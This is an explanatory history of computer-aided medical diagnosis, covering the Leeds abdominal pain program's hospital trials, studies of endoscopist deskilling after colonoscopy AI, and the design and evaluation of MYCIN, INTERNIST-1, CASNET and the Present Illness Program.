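Hospitals at Airedale in Yorkshire and Bangour in Scotland tried the system and reported better diagnosis. The British health department then helped pay for a much larger test. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) described a trial in eight hospitals with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. By then the program ran on desktop machines such as the Apple IIe, and its frequencies came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

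Doctors in this trial could see the program's answer, unlike those in the 1971 trial. The researchers compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period before the system arrived with 12,662 patients treated after it. Nearly all the measures improved.

| Measure | Baseline | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
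| First doctor offered no diagnosis | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Diseased appendices that had perforated | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations that found no surgical emergency, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.34). The other changes were too large to be due to chance, and most appeared in every hospital that had baseline figures. Adams and colleagues estimated that the system had avoided 278 operations and 8,516 nights in hospital over two years. A computer cost £2,500, plus £500 a year to maintain.

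Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients without one fell by 12 points (third row of the table). Some of the 20-point gain in the accuracy of first diagnoses (first row) must therefore have come from doctors committing to a diagnosis more often. A form with a space for the diagnosis would encourage this whether or not a computer read it.

A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. Adams and colleagues thought it impractical to allocate patients at random, because the system influences the doctor, and that influence would carry over to the next patient. They checked that the two periods had similar patients, and at four hospitals they staggered the introduction of the system to allow for the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know they are being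 studied.

### The form, the feedback or the program

Those four hospitals also gave four groups of doctors, 112 in all, different parts of the package. One group used only the form, one used the form and the computer, one used the form and received reports on its own past performance, and one had all three.

Doctors who used only the form raised their diagnostic accuracy from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. Those who also had the computer reached 64.8 per cent, and when doctors received feedback as well, every hospital averaged at least 68 per cent. The form alone accounts for 11 of the 19 points gained with the form and computer together. In a regression analysis, the form and the computer contributed roughly equally to the improvement.

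Hasman thought doctors did better with the form probably because they collected more of the relevant facts. A tired junior doctor at night may forget to ask whether the pain has moved, or to press on the right side of the belly and let go. The form lists each item in the same order, with a definition.

Sutton (1989) reviewed fifteen years of studies in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, criticised them for poor design, selective reporting and unsound conclusions, and judged the program less accurate than doctors. Sutton accepted that patients had done better in hospitals that introduced the system, but attributed much of the effect to structured forms and some to feedback, and wanted future work to concentrate on those.

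In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56 to 62 per cent. The doctors were right in 65 per cent. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

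That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. A program that is less accurate than doctors overall can still help them by catching mistakes they would otherwise make, and the 1986 trial found a further gain of 8 points among doctors who used the computer as well as the form. But the calculation alone does not account for that gain, because using the computer also gave doctors a prompt reply to every completed form, and on-site research assistants ran the machine in many cases. Adams and colleagues wrote that the package had created a climate in which inexperienced doctors were "stimulated and motivated towards doing the work correctly", and they called any argument about the computer's exact role speculative.

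The trial could not separate the program's effect from the effects of everything around it, because it had no group with the same form, the same assistants and equally prompt replies but no probabilities. On the available evidence, the form and the feedback accounted for at least half of the improvement, and the program probably accounted for some of the rest among junior doctors.

### Taking the program elsewhere

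The program's accuracy fell from 92 per cent in Leeds to between 48 and 59 per cent in Scotland. In the 1986 trial, its leading diagnosis was right in 68 per cent of the 5,739 cases for which doctors had used it and the outcome was known. Adams and colleagues pointed out that the original study had relied on registrars, while less senior doctors supplied the findings in their own trial.

Hasman adds two further causes. Doctors in different places understood the same terms differently, which changed the frequencies and could make the program dangerous. Hospitals also received different kinds of patients, so how common each disease was varied between them. In the 1986 figures, non-specific pain made up 51 per cent of cases in the baseline period at the General Infirmary in Leeds and 67 per cent at Whipps Cross, in London. The odds that a patient had non-specific pain, before any examination,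 were therefore about twice as high at Whipps Cross. If the program used the Leeds figure there, it would lean towards surgical disease in every borderline case.

Hasman reports that hospitals in a European project covering 19 countries, and others working with the World Organisation of Gastroenterology, repeated the gains of the 1986 trial, but only after extra work, such as training doctors. Attempts to extend the program to related conditions, including gynaecological disorders and indigestion, did not succeed.

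In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system on trial after hearing good reports from other areas. Only two still used it in routine care twelve months later, according to Clyma and Lancaster's *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993). In the 1986 trial, even with project staff on hand, doctors completed the form for 77 per cent of patients. They personally ran the computer in fewer than half of the cases where the researchers had encouraged them to get an immediate answer. Of the 76 who replied to a survey afterwards, 94 per cent thought the system should be more widely available in hospitals, and 30 per cent said it took too long when they were busy. Hasman put the time at about five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor seeing 15 or 20 a day.

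The US Navy wanted to use the method on submarines. These carry no doctor on patrol, only a hospital corpsman, who has much less training and sole responsibility for the crew's health. Rogers and colleagues pointed out that the crew's youth and good health made matters worse, because a corpsman saw hardly any serious illness and got no practice in recognising it. A corpsman has far more to gain from advice than a Leeds registrar, and five minutes would matter much less. But the Navy faced both of Hasman's problems in a severe form. A crew of healthy young sailors has a different mix of diseases from the patients of a city hospital, and the program would depend on the findings of an examiner with little experience of abdominal disease.

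### Endoscopists without their software

AI for colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, has revived interest in what happens when a diagnostic aid is taken away. The software analyses the video and marks possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A standard measure of an endoscopist's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

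At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only the examinations done without it. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 highly experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients examined with the software off, a drop of 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

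This was another before-and-after comparison, with no control group. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the rate, and more of them were men, which raises it; the drop persisted after adjustment for both. The centres' workload also rose, from 795 examinations before to 1,382 after, counting those with and without AI, even though the later figure omits the first 100 at each centre. Endoscopists with so many more patients might find fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to the software. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

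Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, interpreted the results differently, as skill reallocation. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They thought this harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, and recommended regular sessions with the software off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. They added that if endoscopists get worse at working without AI, the control groups in existing randomised trials may look worse than they should, and the software better.

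The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling except the Polish study. A later prospective trial from Norway did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal.

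The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps, and the Polish endoscopists may have found fewer of those, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before. The two groups also used different products, and the Polish group was still using its product on some days. Both studies included few people, so a modest loss of skill remains possible, but the Norwegian data make a loss as large as the Polish estimate less likely.

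The Leeds surgeons improved during the trial and afterwards drifted back towards their original performance, whereas the Polish endoscopists fell below theirs. The Leeds form made surgeons examine patients more thoroughly and commit themselves to a diagnosis, and they lost that discipline when the form was withdrawn. Polyp software does part of the looking, so an endoscopist who comes to rely on it may look less carefully. A hospital could guard against the Leeds effect by keeping the forms and feedback going, and against the Polish effect by having its endoscopists work without the software from time to time.

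The user's experience may also matter. In Poland, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared six endoscopists in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations than those who had trained without it. The closest modern match to the Leeds surgeons is the group of seven inexperienced endoscopists in Norway. They found polyps in 31.9 per cent of patients before they used the software, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, the last figure was not significantly better than the first.

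## Programs built from experts' rules

By 1973 Anthony Gorry had tried both Bayes' theorem and decision analysis. In *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* (1973), he described the limits of such formal models and argued that complex clinical problems needed a new approach. He thought the programs lacked medical concepts, could not hold a conversation and could not explain their advice.

The kidney program lacked concepts in Gorry's sense. It held numbers linking findings to causes of kidney failure, but nothing in it represented what a kidney does or why a blockage stops it working. Conversation mattered because a doctor could only answer the program's fixed questions, and a specialist who spotted a mistake could not correct it without a programmer. The only explanation for an answer was a column of products like the one in the appendicitis example, which few doctors would consider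 a reason to operate.

Gorry's colleagues in Boston responded by studying how doctors think. A group at Stanford was already trying a different approach, asking specialists for their rules of thumb and having a program apply them.

### MYCIN's rules

Edward Shortliffe went to Stanford in 1970 to study medicine and took a doctorate in computing alongside it. His doctoral project, begun in 1972, became MYCIN, a consultation program that advised on antibiotics for severe infections. Like a specialist, it gave advice when the treating doctor asked for it, and the doctor could reject that advice. Shortliffe worked with Stanley Cohen, the head of clinical pharmacology; Stanton Axline, an infectious disease specialist; and Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist who had worked on DENDRAL, a program that used chemists' rules to work out the structure of molecules.

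The MYCIN team first tried a semantic network, which stores knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links. They modelled it on SCHOLAR, a program that could hold a dialogue about the geography of South America. They then switched to rules, largely because rules had worked in DENDRAL, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter of the team's 1984 book about the project.

One of MYCIN's best-known rules has three conditions: the infection is a primary bacteremia, meaning bacteria in the blood that have not spread from an infection elsewhere; the laboratory grew the organism from a normally sterile part of the body; and the organism probably entered through the gut. If all three hold, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a bacterium that lives in the bowel.

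The group met to discuss real patients from Stanford's wards. The specialists explained what they would conclude and from which facts, and the group wrote this down as rules. By 1975 MYCIN had about 200 rules, all on infections of the blood. It eventually had about 500, and most of the additions concerned meningitis. According to Shortliffe and Shah, an expert could also run a difficult case through the program, review the reasoning behind a poor recommendation, type a new or corrected rule in English, and run the case again to see whether the advice had improved.

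MYCIN's rules were stored separately from the program that applied them, which contained nothing about infections. The Stanford group could therefore replace them with rules on another subject, and it built several later systems on the program without its rules, called "empty MYCIN", or EMYCIN. Warner's heart program had also kept its table of frequencies separate from its equation. But a doctor can read the *Bacteroides* rule and disagree with it, while a cell in Warner's table means little to a doctor.

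### From goal to question

One way to apply rules is to start from the known facts and see what follows. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and the fact A, a program can conclude B and then C. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's book, calls this forward chaining. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a question and works back to the facts that would answer it.

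To identify an organism, MYCIN collects every rule whose conclusion names one and takes them in turn. When it reaches the *Bacteroides* rule, it first checks whether the infection is a primary bacteremia. If the patient's record already contains the answer, it goes on to the next condition. Otherwise it looks for rules that draw conclusions about the type of infection and checks their conditions in the same way, which may involve several more rules. When it needs a fact that no rule can supply, it asks the doctor. *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at Austin, summarizes the procedure in three steps: look the fact up, otherwise try to prove it from a rule, otherwise ask.

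MYCIN kept trying rules after one succeeded, because others might add evidence for the same organism or a different one. To limit the search, the team required each condition in a rule to hold with a certainty above 0.2. If the first condition fell short, MYCIN dropped the rule without asking about the others.

Under this scheme, every question the program asked came from a rule, and the team used this to let doctors ask why the program needed the answer. MYCIN asked for whatever the next rule required, without weighing the burden of a question against the value of its answer as Gorry's test-choosing program did.

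### Certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules had been all or nothing. But Cohen and Axline used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so MYCIN's rules needed a measure of strength. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN team's book, describes how they started with probabilities and gradually gave them up. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed for a definition that connected their new numbers to probability theory.

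Shortliffe and Buchanan published their certainty factor model in 1975. A certainty factor runs from −1, when the evidence disproves a conclusion, to 1, when the evidence proves it. For evidence in favour, the factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a finding raises the probability of a disease from 0.2 to 0.8, the doubt falls by three quarters, from 0.8 to 0.2, so the certainty factor is 0.75.

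Three rules of arithmetic governed most of what MYCIN did with these numbers:

- A set of conditions joined by "and" is as certain as the least certain of them.
- A rule's conclusion gets that certainty multiplied by the strength of the rule.
- If two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, the total is X + Y × (1 − X).

Suppose the doctor is sure that the infection is a primary bacteremia and that the culture came from a sterile site, but enters 0.8 for the gut as the point of entry. The program takes the lowest of the three certainties, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's strength, 0.7, to give *Bacteroides* a certainty of 0.56. If a separate rule supports *Bacteroides* at 0.4, it removes 40 per cent of the remaining 0.44 of doubt, and the total becomes 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736. The order of the rules makes no difference.

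MYCIN at first gave too much weight to contrary evidence. It added up the evidence for a conclusion and the evidence against it separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine moderately strong rules could bring the support to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just under the threshold, so the program ignored the organism. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the team, changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. The same evidence then gave 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.99.

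After MYCIN had calculated a certainty for each organism, it ranked the organisms by certainty, cut the list at the largest gap between two neighbors, and searched for drugs to cover those above the cut.

Some of the strengths in MYCIN's rules came from published statistics, such as how often each organism causes meningitis at a given age. Most were specialists' judgments, which combined probability with how much was at stake. A rule for patients with burns pointed to *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics. Ledley and Lusted had kept probability and value separate, but a doctor who read 0.7 in a MYCIN rule could not tell whether the organism was likely or merely dangerous. The number might also reflect how much the specialist trusted the rule.

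Except in rules that reach a conclusion with certainty, the strengths in MYCIN's rules cluster around 0.8 and 0.2, so the specialists were clearly not making fine distinctions.

### Arguments inside the project

In February 1976 the team argued by email about the meningitis rules that Victor Yu, a physician on the project, was writing. Yu gave many of the rules strengths of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. One such rule could not pass the 0.2 threshold alone, but several together could. Yu's supporters compared this to a clinician gathering small clues until they justify treatment.

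William Clancey, then a student, objected that a fact could be evidence and yet have no effect until other facts were added. He thought this undermined the point of having rules, because each rule was supposed to be a separate piece of knowledge that made sense by itself. Worse, the program would add up clues that no doctor would put together. A specialist who saw some of these combinations would stop and ask why anyone had given this patient steroids, while MYCIN would add 0.1 to the total. Yu replied that the conditions were in separate rules because they were independent of one another.

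Janice Aikins, another member of the team, doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without disrupting the other rules. She had also heard from a Stanford professor of infectious diseases that East Coast specialists would probably disagree with Stanford's numbers. Defining the numbers more exactly would only invite that disagreement.

The arithmetic had quirks, some of which the team listed. Weak evidence adds up quickly: ten rules that support the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 each give 0.89 if all their conditions are fully met. The result also depends on how a specialist words a rule. If any of three findings suggests a disease at 0.5 and the patient has all three, a single rule joining the findings with "or" gives a certainty of 0.5, while three separate rules, the form the team encouraged, give 0.875.

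### The assumption came back

Heckerman recounts in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that many artificial intelligence researchers distrusted Bayesian methods when certainty factors appeared, and that the factors became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems. They appealed partly because they seemed to require neither thousands of frequencies nor the assumption of conditional independence.

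J. Barclay Adams, of the computer laboratory at the Massachusetts General Hospital, showed in 1976 that MYCIN's certainty factors removed the need for frequencies but not the need to assume independence. Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* derives MYCIN's rule for combining evidence from ordinary probability theory. The derivation works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with the disease and in the population as a whole. Warner had needed only independence within each disease. The stronger assumption is almost never true of useful findings, because two findings caused by the same disease tend to turn up in the same people.

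In the invented patient with belly pain, tenderness low on the right raises the probability of appendicitis from 0.3 to 0.667, a certainty factor of 0.52. A stab of pain when the doctor stops pressing would by itself raise it from 0.3 to 0.6, a factor of 0.43. MYCIN's formula combines the two factors into 0.73, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81. If the second finding adds no information to the first, the correct probability is still 0.667, so the formula counts the same evidence twice, as the Bayesian calculation did.

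Adams also showed that a specialist could not choose the factors freely. If a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one finding has a factor of 0.7, then under the assumptions any second favourable finding must have a factor below 0.04, or the probability of the disease would exceed 1. A specialist who assigned factors one rule at a time could not know this.

Adams also gave an example in which certainty factors ranked a less likely disease above a more likely one. Evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more likely, but its certainty factor is 0.5, while the second's is 0.75. Certainty factors measure how much the evidence has changed the probability, so this can happen unless all the diseases started out equally common.

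Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that the original definition of certainty factors did not fit the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. Heckerman proposed keeping the formulas and redefining the factors in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of a finding among patients with the disease divided by its rate among patients without the disease. For a ratio L above 1, one version sets the factor at 1 − 1/L. A factor of 0.56 then means a ratio of 2.27, and a factor of 0.4 means 1.67. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3.79, which converts back to a factor of 0.736. Under this definition, MYCIN's formula is Bayes' theorem without the prior probability. It still requires findings to be conditionally independent, both among patients with the disease and among those without it.

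By then the Stanford group had answered critics with an experiment. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded the strength of every rule to a coarser scale and reran the ten meningitis cases from a formal evaluation of the program. With five steps, for instance, the only possible strengths were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Steps on the scale | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
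|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

Even on the crudest scale, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. The team attributed this to MYCIN's short chains of reasoning, to the fact that a single rule often settled a conclusion, and to the range of bacteria that one antibiotic kills, which means a wrong list of organisms can still lead to the right prescription. Adams had already suggested that short chains and simple hypotheses explained MYCIN's success, and warned that errors might matter more in other fields.

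The experiment supports only a narrower claim, that the exact strengths mattered little in the ten cases tested. This is partly because the five-step scale left the most common strengths, 0.2 and 0.8, unchanged. The experiment did not vary the formula, so a program that counted the same evidence twice with precise numbers would still have done so with round ones. The better defence of MYCIN is that such errors matter less when choosing antibiotics. As the team acknowledged, a program that had to name a single disease would not have had this protection.

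Shortliffe had written an internal memo in January 1976 that made several of Adams's points and recommended looking closely at a version with prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already performing well. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks as a replacement. These networks draw diseases and findings as points and connect those that depend on one another. Someone building a network can record that tenderness and the stab of pain go together, and has to supply extra numbers only where such a link exists. Gorry had already allowed for dependent findings, but a network represents them systematically.

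### INTERNIST-1: scoring disease profiles

MYCIN dealt with a few kinds of infection, but Jack Myers at Pittsburgh wanted a program for the whole of internal medicine. Myers, a renowned diagnostician who had stepped down as head of medicine, worked on it with the computer scientist Harry Pople. Medical students, including Randolph Miller, spent elective periods each reading the literature on one disease, and Myers added his personal experience. After years of work, the program described about 650 disorders using some 4,500 possible findings.

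INTERNIST-1 described each disease with a profile listing the findings that occur in it, rather than with if-then rules like MYCIN's. Each finding in a profile had two ratings. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, recorded how strongly it suggested the disease, and its frequency, from 1 to 5, recorded how often patients with the disease had it. Every finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, for how much it needed an explanation regardless of the disease. A disease gained points for the patient's findings that it could explain. It lost points for expected findings that the patient did not have and for important findings that it left unexplained.

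Suppose a patient has jaundice, nausea, breathlessness and swollen ankles. In a simplified version with invented ratings, hepatitis gains 3 points for the jaundice and 2 for the nausea, but loses 2 because the patient lacks a common finding and 5 because it does not explain the breathlessness and swelling, for a score of −2. Gallstones gain 3 for the jaundice but lose 4 because the patient has no pain, 1 for the nausea and 5 for the breathlessness and swelling, for a score of −7. The real program worked on the same principle but gave disproportionately more points to higher ratings.

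Suppose a patient has findings that suggest hepatitis, along with breathlessness and swelling that probably come from something else, such as heart failure. A program that only ranked diseases would treat heart failure as a rival to hepatitis, although a patient can have both. INTERNIST-1 treated two diseases as rivals only if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Gallstones would compete with hepatitis here because they explain nothing that hepatitis doesn't. Heart failure also explains the breathlessness and swelling, so the program would set it aside for later. It asked questions to separate the rivals, and when one scored far enough ahead of the others, it accepted that diagnosis, removed the findings it explained, and started again on the rest. It also gave extra points to diseases linked to one it had already accepted.

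Unlike Warner's program, INTERNIST-1 therefore needed no separate entries for combinations of diseases. Its 650 disorders would have made more than 210,000 pairs. But it diagnosed diseases one at a time. If the first diagnosis was wrong, or if the program attributed to the first disease a fever caused by the second, it had less evidence left for finding the second.

Pople came to think that the main difficulty in diagnosis was working out which diseases to choose among, rather than making the choice. In the chapter *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, Pople noted that designers often treat diagnosis as a choice among a fixed set of alternatives. In the belly pain trials at Leeds, the designers could fix that set in advance at seven diagnoses. In general internal medicine, somebody first has to work out which diseases are alternative explanations for which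 findings.

### CASNET: causes of glaucoma

Casimir Kulikowski, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, had written a dissertation on diagnosing thyroid disease by pattern recognition. The results were hard to explain to doctors. Kulikowski (2019) recalls in *Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)* that this difficulty led to the idea of representing how a disease develops. Kulikowski and a doctoral student, Sholom Weiss, built a causal network, and the ophthalmologist Aran Safir suggested trying it on glaucoma, a group of eye diseases that damage sight, usually through raised pressure in the eye.

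CASNET described glaucoma at three levels. The bottom level held observations, such as an eye pressure reading of 45 millimetres of mercury, about twice the upper limit of normal. The middle level held states of the eye, joined by causal links. In one form of glaucoma, for example, the angle through which fluid drains closes, the pressure rises and damages the optic nerve, and the patient loses part of the visual field. The top level held disease categories, each defined by a pattern of states. High pressure with a closed angle leads to a different diagnosis and treatment from high pressure with an open one.

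The middle level let the program do things that a table of frequencies could not. If the doctor had found high pressure and a loss of vision but had not examined the nerve, the program could infer nerve damage, since it lies between the two on the causal path. The program based its prognosis on states further along the path that the patient had not yet reached. The network also included treatments and the states they act on, so it could represent the course of the disease with and without treatment.

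CASNET's causal model of glaucoma came closer than the other programs to the medical concepts that Gorry had found missing. The approach depended on knowing the mechanism of a disease. It suited glaucoma well because the chain of causes is short and an ophthalmologist can check it at several points by direct measurement. Much of internal medicine lacks causal chains that are so short and easy to measure. INTERNIST-1 could include a disease whose cause nobody understood, because a profile needed only a list of findings.

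### The Present Illness Program: taking a history

In Boston, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and doctors at Tufts responded to Gorry's criticisms by building the Present Illness Program. Gorry worked on it with the kidney specialists William Schwartz and Jerome Kassirer and with Stephen Pauker, a cardiologist who could program. They wanted it to imitate a doctor's first minutes with a patient, starting from a single complaint and deciding what to ask next.

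The researchers watched clinicians work through cases, asked them to describe their reasoning, and also examined their own reasoning. The program stored what they learned in frames, a structure that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had proposed for describing a typical situation and what to expect in it. A frame for a kidney disease would list its typical findings and point to its causes, complications and the diseases easily mistaken for it.

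Rutgers University's *Proceedings of the First Annual A.I.M. Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Workshop* (1975) describes how the frames worked. The program kept all of them in long-term memory and used short-term memory for the current case. A complaint such as swollen legs brought a few disease frames into short-term memory, and the program also considered frames closely linked to those. It asked about the findings these frames predicted, and the answers confirmed a hypothesis, weakened it or suggested another. The program could therefore reach likely hypotheses quickly, without working through everything in long-term memory.

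MYCIN started with a goal and tried every rule that might help reach it. Doctors do not usually work this way, and the Present Illness Program imitated them by using the patient's complaint to suggest possible diseases. It would not consider a disease that no finding suggested, a weakness it shared with doctors. Ledley and Lusted had thought that most diagnostic errors arose this way.

### Whether to copy the doctor

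All four groups presented their programs on the opening morning of the Rutgers workshop in June 1975, and participants could try several systems at terminals. The groups understood their work differently. The Boston group was simulating clinicians. Pople and Myers wanted INTERNIST-1 to form hypotheses early and then test them, as psychologists had observed expert diagnosticians doing, but they invented the scoring themselves.

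Suppes asked the MYCIN team early on whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think, and they answered that they were doing neither. They wanted a program whose decisions were as good as an expert's and whose reasons made sense to experts and practising doctors. They did not mind that the program's reasoning matched nobody's thoughts. Adams nevertheless assumed that they were imitating physicians and proposed judging them by how closely they came to perfect imitation.

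There were good reasons to copy how experts reason. A doctor can follow an argument that resembles their own and notice where it goes wrong. Experts also cope every day with missing findings, several diseases at once and poorly defined problems, all of which had caused trouble for the probability programs. Copying experts looked like the quickest way to build a program that could do the same.

At the workshop, William Yamamoto, a clinical engineer at George Washington University, pointed out that the programs copied academic physicians, who mostly see the most severe disease. He listed what doctors would count as intelligent behaviour and found the programs strong on choosing between alternatives and solving problems. They had contributed nothing on initiative and invention, and had made no real progress on weighing what a decision means for the patient's family. The programs therefore imitated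 only part of what a doctor does, and most family doctors seldom need that part in its hardest form.

Experts are also an imperfect source. The Leeds program had been less accurate with doctors' estimates than with frequencies counted from records. The strengths of MYCIN's rules were doctors' estimates too, and nobody had enough records to replace them. The Leeds result suggests using records where enough exist, but an expert's rule may be the best information available where they do not, as with rare diseases and unusual combinations. The argument over copying the doctor depended partly on whether a program's builders had enough records, and this differed from one program to another.

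Ralph Engle, a veteran of the Cornell blood disease project, told the workshop that computers would be fully useful only when people learned which parts of intelligence suited humans and which suited machines, and found a way to combine them. From 1983 Miller took INTERNIST-1 in that direction by rebuilding it as Quick Medical Reference, on the principle that the doctor knows the patient far better than any program can. The new program kept INTERNIST-1's disease profiles, which Miller considered the most useful part, and offered about a dozen separate tools. A doctor could ask which diseases cause a finding, or how best to screen for a disease, and could adjust the program's list of diagnoses.

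## How the programs were tested against doctors

Warner's team could check a heart diagnosis with a catheter, and the Leeds surgeons often learned the correct diagnosis when they operated. MYCIN's builders had no comparable check, because their program recommended treatment, and did so before the laboratory had identified the organism, when even a good specialist has to guess.

In *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of its 1984 book, the MYCIN team explained why the program's advice was hard to judge. The organism that the laboratory eventually grew was an unreliable standard, because MYCIN could reasonably recommend drugs for the four most likely bacteria and the culture could then grow a fifth that no specialist would have expected. The patient's recovery was also unreliable, since some patients die of an overwhelming infection despite the best treatment and others get better on the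 wrong drug. The team decided to call MYCIN's advice correct if experts with the same information agreed with it, even when the experts turned out to be wrong. The result then depended on which experts the team asked and how much they agreed with one another.

### Judges who knew it was a computer

For Shortliffe's 1974 thesis, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, some of them still fellows, reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia. Each ran one case at the terminal and read printouts of the other 14. They approved of just under 75 per cent of the advice. They complained that they could not get a feel for a patient by reading the program's questions and the answers, and they seemed to hold the program to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. Critics pointed out that all five worked where the team had built MYCIN, and that prescribing habits and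 bacterial resistance vary by region.

In the mid-1970s the team tried again with ten specialists, five of them from other centres. It paid each a small fee and sent them copies of the patients' charts instead of the printouts. Some took more than a year to return the forms. Approval was again about 75 per cent, even though the team had since refined the rules considerably.

These judges also knew that the advice came from a computer, and some of their comments were about computers in general. One judge, who had not seen the patient, doubted that the machine had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and thought a doctor would have to see the patient to tell.

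The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90 per cent of cases before anyone used it on the wards. The result of 75 per cent was discouraging, but nobody knew what a human specialist would have scored with the same judges.

### The blinded trial

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the third evaluation of the program, compared it with nine human prescribers on ten patients with meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked the patients from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. All ten were hard to diagnose. The group had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases.

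The researchers summarised each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and progress up to the start of treatment. They then collected ten prescriptions per patient. One was MYCIN's, and another was the treatment the county hospital's doctors had given. The rest came from five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a fellow in the specialty, a resident and a medical student, none of them connected with the project. These eight could consult any book and take as long as they liked.

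Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on treating meningitis judged the prescriptions. They received them in random order and in a uniform format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each judge first wrote down their own treatment, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two marks as "acceptable".

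| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
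| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent acceptable ratings. MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings in 80, and most judges approved its prescriptions in the same number of cases as the treating doctors'. Yu and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers. Their totals and test statistic imply that two prescribers had to be roughly 28 percentage points apart to differ significantly, and only the student was that far behind MYCIN. The trial is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists for patients like these, but weak evidence that it prescribed better.

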